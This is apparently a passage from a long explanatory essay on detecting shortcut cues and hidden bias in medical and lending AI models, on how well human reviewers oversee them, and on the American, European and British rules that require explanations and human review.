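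In silent running, the model processes real patients' X-rays while staff work as usual and never see its output. This was the only check that exposed the fault without anyone suspecting drains. It worked because the hospital tested the model on patients whose diagnosis was still open, and a patient's first X-ray usually comes before treatment. Had the hospital run the model on every X-ray, including those taken to check on treatment, the result would have been about 86% again. Abdelqader and colleagues tell clinicians to ask first what decision the tool changes, and the answer determines which patients to test it on.

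Silent running is slow, since collapsed lungs are uncommon, and it can't show how staff will respond to the output. It also needs a trustworthy diagnosis to compare with the model's output. If the radiologist and the model both miss a collapsed lung, the model's answer will count as correct.

Monitoring after release is better at detecting change than at finding a fault that was there from the start. Suppose doctors begin treating small collapses without a drain, and the share of collapsed-lung patients who have a drain falls from 80% to 40%. The model will then catch only 68% of collapsed lungs. With 30 cases a month, it would catch about 20 instead of 26, a drop the hospital could notice within a few months. Abdelqader and colleagues list other changes that can degrade a model, such as new laboratory equipment or a different mix of patients, and report that models built before the COVID-19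 pandemic performed unpredictably during it.

Once radiologists see a model's output, the diagnoses they record are no longer independent of it. If a radiologist accepts the model's miss, the records won't show that it was a miss, so the hospital would need someone to read a sample of X-rays without the model.

### Comparing heat maps across a whole collection

The tests above work best when someone already suspects a cue. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) looked for cues that nobody had suspected. They studied a deep neural network and an older type of image classifier, both of which recognised objects in a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both models identified horses accurately.

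The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's often highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming the picture's source. When the researchers cut out the tag, the older model's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the network's barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model's classification changed from car to horse.

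Checking heat maps one at a time is slow, so the researchers automated part of the work. Their software makes a heat map for every picture of a given class and groups the maps that look alike. A person then looks at examples from each group to see what they have in common. The horse pictures fell into four groups. In one, the model had used the horse and rider, and in another, hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. In the other two, it had used the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

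The method also found a fault in the network, which had seemed the sounder of the two. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers' software had padded the edges of any that weren't square. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this fault when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand.

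A person still has to recognise that a group rests on a bad reason, and with medical images that may take a specialist. The method is also better suited to cues in a specific part of the image than to those that affect all of it, such as a difference in sharpness between two hospitals' X-rays. Such a difference might not produce a distinctive group, just as heat maps failed to reveal the blurred backgrounds in experiments by Adebayo and colleagues.

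### Switching off features inside the network

Researchers can also look for the cue inside the network. Each layer turns an image into a long list of numbers, and a feature such as a chest drain may correspond to a pattern across that list. To find the pattern, they can average the lists for X-rays with drains and subtract the average for those without. If each list had only two numbers and the averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2), the difference would be (4, 0), so the first number would carry the information about drains. If the researchers then set that number to the same value for every X-ray, later layers couldn't use it.

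*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays. The training set contained 576 X-rays with both a collapsed lung and a drain and 576 with neither, so a model could score perfectly by detecting drains. The models were then tested on 100 patients, 25 for each combination of lung and drain. Accuracy in the worst-scoring group was 33.3% after ordinary training and 56.0% after training on balanced data, where drains gave no clue. Erasing the drain pattern, or penalising the model during training for depending on it, closed most of the gap between those two results.

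The researchers also tried to find the cue without naming it in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few patterns, ideally ones that people can interpret. From its 12,288 patterns, they kept the 120 that best separated X-rays with and without a collapsed lung, and asked Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's language model, to score how likely each was to be a false cue. It picked out drains, as well as heart-monitor leads, printed text and the borders of the image. Penalising these patterns worked as well as training on balanced data, and in several versions better.

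This is promising, but the test was easier than the one a hospital faces. Claude got no labels saying which patients had drains, but the 600 X-rays used to work out the pattern came from a set that the researchers had balanced for drains. They also chose the settings by checking accuracy on each drain group. Someone who had never thought of drains could do neither. The score to match was also low, since the 56% from balanced training is little better than guessing. Each group had 25 patients, so a single patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that develops such methods.

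It is also hard to tell whether a network uses a feature it contains. Muhumuza and Kalenzi studied a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and uses components called attention heads to decide which patches to draw on. One of its 144 heads concentrated on the top left corner in 123 of 200 chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, apparently because of text printed there. When the researchers painted over the text, the head gave the lungs about 1.5 times as much weight as before in those 123 images, but no more than before in the rest.

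Muhumuza and Kalenzi then switched that head off in a similar network trained to diagnose chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed in 10 of the 200 images, and no more often in those where the head had concentrated on the corner. Switching off two more heads as well changed 20 diagnoses, again with no difference between the groups. They conclude that the network stores the information about the text in many places, so switching off a few heads leaves the rest of it intact. A simpler explanation is that the network doesn't use the text for its diagnosis. Painting over the text and counting how many diagnoses changed would help to decide between the two explanations.

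Ahsan and Wallace ran a similar experiment on language models in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025). They searched inside two of Google's Gemma-2 models for patterns that predicted a patient's race from hospital notes. The strongest pattern responded to phrases such as "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison. When they amplified it, the smaller model became 51 percentage points more likely to say that a patient might become belligerent, and the larger model 80 points more likely. The experiment revealed this effect, though the models never mentioned race in their written reasons.

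Switching the pattern off helped less. It cut the share of Black patients in invented cases of cocaine abuse from 88% to 46%. But in more realistic tasks, such as judging from a patient's notes whether they were at risk of a condition, switching off several race patterns barely changed the answers. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the gap between Black and White patients in four of five tests, but overcorrected in the fifth. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic notes, race may be too entangled with medical information to remove separately.

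A lending experiment revealed a hidden signal that ordinary testing would have missed. In the preliminary paper *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two Bank of England staff writing in a personal capacity, gave language models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was more common among Black or White Americans. Approval rates were the same for both, but the two sets of applications produced different patterns inside the models. Amplifying that difference in the middle layers reversed nearly all decisions of some types.

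That does not make the models' ordinary decisions unfair. The researchers added the difference at 5 to 40 times its natural size, which shows only what the signal could do when amplified. The signal matters more if someone later alters the model. Retraining fewer than 6,000 of the model's settings was enough to make it consistently biased, and another language model could produce bias by rewording the prompt. A lender that tested the original model and then adapted it would need to test it again. The researchers could not trace the signal to particular features with sparse autoencoders, so they had nothing specific to switch off.

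### Why a developer may find what a doctor misses

People who investigate models can spot wrong reasons more easily than people who use them, partly because they see more cases. If a tag appears on a fifth of the pictures, someone who looks at one heat map has a 20% chance of seeing it highlighted, and someone who looks at 20 has a 99% chance. If it appears on only 2%, 20 heat maps give a 33% chance and 200 give 98%. One highlighted tag could still be a fluke. Investigators can check by looking for others like it, and by editing the picture and running the model again, which a doctor with a patient waiting usually can't do.

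Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI report on one patient, from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors the system over many cases and can have it retrained or redesigned. A radiologist who suspects a fault can reject the report, but the model can make the same mistake with later patients. If ten radiologists each notice one strange result and have nowhere to report it, the hospital won't know about any of them.

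Finding these faults takes medical knowledge as well as expertise in machine learning. A developer might see a highlighted tube without realising that it means the patient has already been treated, and it took a radiologist to notice that a well-known network was missing collapsed lungs in patients without drains. Developers may also prefer not to find a fault in a product they are about to sell, which is a reason for hospitals to run some of these checks themselves.

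### Checking the people who check the model

A hospital can ask doctors to record their own judgement before they see the model's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this kind of design in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an online experiment in which 199 people chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in meals. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants accepted wrong suggestions less often than people who got the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced overreliance, so a hospital that chose software based on doctors' preferences could easily reject the safest version.

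If people record a first answer before they see the AI's advice, the hospital can see what the advice changed. An ordinary hospital record isn't enough, because it contains only the final decision. Without the pathology experts' first answers, nobody could have counted how often they switched from right to wrong. The experts still moved towards the AI's figure, so recording a first answer does not stop people from abandoning it.

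A hospital could measure how often reviewers catch mistakes by planting wrong outputs among the real ones. If it planted 40 in a queue of 2,000 and staff caught 24, the detection rate would be 60%. With so few planted errors, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 75%, and the hospital would learn almost nothing about any one reviewer. The software must reveal each planted error before anyone acts on it. Airport security already does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then telling the screener they were fake. In medicine, experiments with deliberately wrong advice have mostly used invented patients or stored images.

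Staff who know about planted errors will probably check more carefully. That is good for patients, but the measured catch rate may be higher than it would be without planting. The planted errors also have to resemble the model's real ones. If staff only ever see absurd suggestions, they will catch nearly all of them, and the hospital will learn little about whether they would notice when the model misses a collapsed lung in a patient without a drain.

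Routing sends some cases to people and leaves others to the model. It has the best evidence from real use, because the Swedish breast screening trial used a risk score to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. A different approach sends people only the cases where the model is unsure. The lung injury study tested this only by calculation, and the approach fails when a shortcut makes the model confident and wrong.

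A partial remedy is to have people also read a random sample of the cases the model is confident about, without seeing its answer. Suppose the model confidently clears 10,000 X-rays and is wrong about 50 of them. A radiologist who reads a random 500 has a 92% chance of being given at least one of the missed cases, which could prompt an investigation. But the sample will include only two or three of the 50 on average, so the other patients depend on how quickly the hospital acts on what the radiologist finds.

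## What does the law ask of explanation and human review?

Most of the checks a hospital could run on a model, such as planting false outputs, are voluntary. The law more often requires an organisation to give reasons to the people its decisions affect, or to keep a human in charge of those decisions. Several of the American documents that bank lawyers discussed most in 2026 create no duties.

### Reasons for a refused borrower

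The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires American lenders to state their principal reasons for refusing an application. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, Regulation B. In a circular to other enforcers, the CFPB (2023) pointed out that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor".

A letter can meet this standard and still give the applicant little information. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. Lenders may also choose the principal reasons by more than one method, so two lenders with identical scorecards could lawfully give the same applicant different reasons.

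In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), the CFPB rejected the defence that a lender can't work out the reasons for a black-box model's decision. It withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the circular only interpreted. The law firm Krieg DeVault advised that a lender still can't excuse missing reasons by calling its technology too complicated or opaque to understand.

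Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons. The CFPB's 2023 circular said that lenders may not simply tick the nearest reason if it is inaccurate or not specific enough. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

Colorado goes further from 1 January 2027. Banks there will have to disclose that they use AI, show customers all the data the AI used in refusing them, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (*Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, PYMNTS, 2026). An applicant whose file wrongly showed missed payments could then find the error even if the refusal letter gave a different reason. But the data wouldn't show how much each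 item counted, which Glenn Rodríguez also didn't know when he found a mistake in his COMPAS answers.

The duty to give reasons has survived, but federal protection against biased outcomes has shrunk. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking rule that hit one group much harder without good business justification, even if it didn't mean to discriminate. Amendments to Regulation B that took effect on 21 July 2026 state that ECOA doesn't authorise such claims. Two civil rights and community groups sued in October to overturn the amendments, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026). National Law Review's *CFPB Updates ECOA Baseline Review Procedures* reports that the CFPB also deleted disparate impact from its examination procedures.

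The change matters particularly for black boxes, because disparate impact claims start from outcomes. Previously, a woman refused by a model that had inferred her sex from eleven lawful inputs could compare approval rates without knowing how the model worked. Her refusal letter might accurately list her occupation and spending patterns without revealing that the model had used them to infer her sex. She must now show that the lender treated her differently because of her sex, which is hard if nobody chose to. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

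### Explaining a score in Europe

European data protection law generally forbids basing decisions that seriously affect a person solely on automated processing. Where it allows such decisions, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". For a long time, companies could easily answer both rules by saying that a person somewhere made the final decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited companies' ability to avoid the rules on automated decisions by saying that someone else makes the final decision. The case was about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had scored a woman's creditworthiness before a lender refused her a loan. When she asked how the score worked, SCHUFA described its method in general terms and withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held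 that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, only the lender would have to explain the decision, and it would not have the information to do so.

How strongly a lender draws on a score is a question of fact. Counting overrides isn't enough to answer it, because some overrides may be token changes.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand, and that sending her a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested telling her how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

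Telling an applicant what change would have altered the decision is more useful than giving her a list of factors. The three invented lending models all refused the same applicant, and a higher card limit would have led only one of them to approve. A European applicant could learn which kind of model had refused her, whereas an American applicant might get a letter that lists "share of limits used" and have to guess. If a company says that an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in an explanation. Neither Loomis nor the judge in his case ever saw the model's weights.

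Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. Unlike the data protection rule, it also applies when a person makes the decision based on the system's output. It covers uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and several kinds of police work. Ordinary diagnosis is not on the list, so the article will help borrowers more than patients.

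An organisation that must explain a decision may still lack the information to do so. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank on hiring systems built on another company's general-purpose model. They found that the company building such a system may lack the technical information it needs to prove that it complies with the Act. The employer that buys the system is then poorly placed to oversee it or to explain a rejection to a candidate.

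### A reviewer who can say no

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. For face search and other remote identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police. Two confirmations would add little if both people compared the same pair of photographs.

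Awareness is a weak remedy, since faulty suggestions misled even the physicians in the Pakistani trial, who had AI training. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a system might comply even if they missed half. Nobody will know for some time how regulators apply the article, because in 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products that its safety laws already regulate.

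In a September 2026 report, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop isn't meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that the system hasn't simply shaped. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and time to act on that view.

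The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks, takes a similar position in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a guide for its examiners issued on 4 November. The title is the federal government's new name for AI. The guide distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an output before anyone uses it, from a human on the loop, who watches a system act on its own and can step in, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Reviewers may need enough expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject or halt an action. Approving decisions in bulk may undermine the oversight, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). If reviewers only click to approve, the bank may have no meaningful oversight, according to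 the National Law Review.

An employee who approves 400 loan decisions in an eight-hour shift has an average of 72 seconds for each, so an examiner could doubt that the employee reads the files without seeing inside the model. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC's guide treats AI that makes credit decisions in real time as a critical use, and one test of such a system is whether the bank can trace an output well enough to write a refusal letter. The OCC says it prepared the guide with AI's help and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. Its examiners will now have to check similar assurances from banks.

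Courts have asked for less. Wisconsin's Supreme Court relied on warnings and on the judge making the final decision. The Kentucky ruling on face matches was stricter, but it concerned a detective who had allegedly done no further checking.

### Checking the model itself

American bank supervisors used guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7 from 2011 until 17 April 2026, when they replaced it with SR 26-2, introduced in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text keeps the idea of "effective challenge", in which independent subject experts, senior enough to get a model changed, look for its faults. It describes sound practice as testing a model's design as well as comparing its predictions with what happened. For some models, interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical than examining the theory. The Federal Reserve's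 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* also warns that an accurate, sound model can be dangerous if people misuse it, as the pneumonia model would have been if doctors had used it to send asthmatic patients home.

Banks don't have to follow this guidance, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can act if poor control of models leads to illegal or unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The version from the OCC (2026) also dropped a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models.

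SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast, and tells banks to rely on their general risk controls instead. Two guides for examiners partly fill the gap. State supervisors published theirs on 16 September 2026, and Mondaq reports that it directs examiners to ask for an inventory of every AI tool a bank uses, including those inside suppliers' products. It also reminds them that a lender using AI must still give specific reasons for a refusal. The OCC's guide suggests limits on how fast an agent can act and ways to shut it down, which many banks seem to lack. Neither guide imposes new duties. A bank must give accurate reasons for refusing a loan, but the advice on making sure those reasons are good is optional.

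A US Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires brokers with direct access to the market to have automatic controls that block orders beyond preset limits, but it doesn't require anyone to explain a trade. The commission fined Knight Capital $12 million in 2013 for breaking the rule. SR 26-2, by contrast, excludes most simple rule-based software from its definition of a model, so it probably wouldn't cover a program like Knight's even at a bank.

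In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) authority over software that advises doctors can depend on whether they can review its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some of these programs from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. Programs that analyse medical images can't qualify, so the FDA would still regulate the X-ray and skin cancer models. A program that suggests treatments from a patient's records might be exempt.

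In January 2026 the FDA loosened its reading of this exemption. In its earlier guidance, the agency expected such software to offer doctors several options. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

The exemption assumes that doctors who can review the basis will do so, and will notice if it is bad. The experiments give little support for this. In Jabbour's trial, heat maps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. The care-management score used cost as a stand-in for need, which would also have looked reasonable to a doctor who read the basis of the score. A doctor can probably check a reminder about a drug interaction, because the basis is a published fact. A list of inputs does little to help a doctor check a risk estimate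 that combines forty of them.

### Can a reviewer make a bad tool acceptable?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy scholar Ben Green, surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's output, and some demand that officials' involvement be meaningful. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also thinks the policies legitimise tools that an agency could not defend on their own merits. The agency and the vendor can answer doubts about a faulty score by pointing to the official who has the final say, and that official takes the blame when something goes wrong.

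Loomis's case fits this argument. The court accepted a secret score that nobody had validated in Wisconsin, largely because a judge would treat it as one factor among several. The sheriff in Florida likewise described a false match as a lead, which made the detective responsible for it.

Green would shift the burden to the institution. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for that decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification. Radiologists using AI to screen for breast cancer in Sweden could provide the evidence on oversight, because a trial measured how they performed with it. Police forces that rely on a detective and a photo lineup to catch false matches would have trouble providing it.

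Green's criticism still applies to the OCC's guide, the British committee's report and Article 14, because none of them requires anyone to measure whether reviewers catch mistakes. The guide and the report do call for a capable reviewer with time and authority, and Article 14 makes the developer responsible for building a system that people can oversee. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree with much of Green's diagnosis but want to repair oversight rather than abandon it. They note that companies tell users to audit and double-check what AI agents do while giving them almost no means of doing so. They want developers to build in those means and employers to protect the skills that reviewers lose through long use of automation.

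A harder objection is that Green's standard could be stricter on the tool than on the process it replaces. Nobody made judges prove that they could predict re-offending before letting them set bail, and established risk tools predicted it better than untrained people did when researchers tested both. If an agency can't afford the evidence, it may keep an unaided process that is worse. Green could fairly answer that an algorithm repeats the same mistake in thousands of cases and that an agency buying one must justify its choice.

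A reviewer can also be worth having in case the model fails, even if average accuracy doesn't improve. And someone has to hear objections, such as a man's claim, backed by time cards, that he was 400 miles away. An agency that relies on these reasons should acknowledge that they don't show the tool is sound, and should check that its reviewers hear objections and notice failures.

### What a doctor risks by disagreeing

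All these rules assume that reviewers are free to override the model, but malpractice law may discourage them from doing so. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues gave mock jurors two simulated lawsuits against radiologists. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a missed lung cancer led to the patient's death.

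When the AI had flagged the condition and the radiologist had disagreed, jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time in the first case and 78.7% in the second. In both cases they did so less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, even though the radiologist's mistake was the same. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they were told the AI's error rate.

These were mock jurors judging invented cases. In a real trial, expert witnesses and lawyers would argue about the AI's reliability. Experts told Bettelheim that there are few legal precedents, but doctors can become cautious without them.

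Suppose a radiologist disagrees with the AI about 1,000 flagged scans and is right about 995 of them. Overriding every flag would leave five patients with a missed disease, and if they sued, their lawyers could show the jury the AI's warning. Sending all 1,000 patients for another scan would protect the radiologist, but 995 of them would have a needless test that they or their insurers paid for. Whether finding five diseases justifies 995 extra scans depends on the disease and the scan, but following the flag reduces the radiologist's own legal risk in every case.

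The same pressure applies when the AI finds nothing, because a radiologist who looks no further and misses a cancer can cite the AI's result as a partial defence. That weakens the incentive to look for a collapsed lung without a chest drain, which is where human review is needed. The pressure also makes the evidence on overrides harder to interpret, since the radiologists who came to reject fewer of an AI tool's blood clot findings may have decided that disagreeing was not worth the risk.

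Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim found that people held physicians more liable than the AI's vendor, the hospital that bought it or the regulator. Doctors therefore answer for a tool they often did not choose and cannot inspect. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants vendors to carry insurance and disclose how well their products perform.

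Disclosure looks like the safer part of that proposal, since jurors who knew the AI's error rate were more lenient towards doctors who had disagreed with it. A shield that covered only harm caused by the AI could backfire, because it would protect doctors who accepted a wrong answer but not those who rejected a right one, making it even safer legally to follow the model. Bernstein's team found that doctors could also reduce their legal risk by double-checking the AI's results, though some may not have time.
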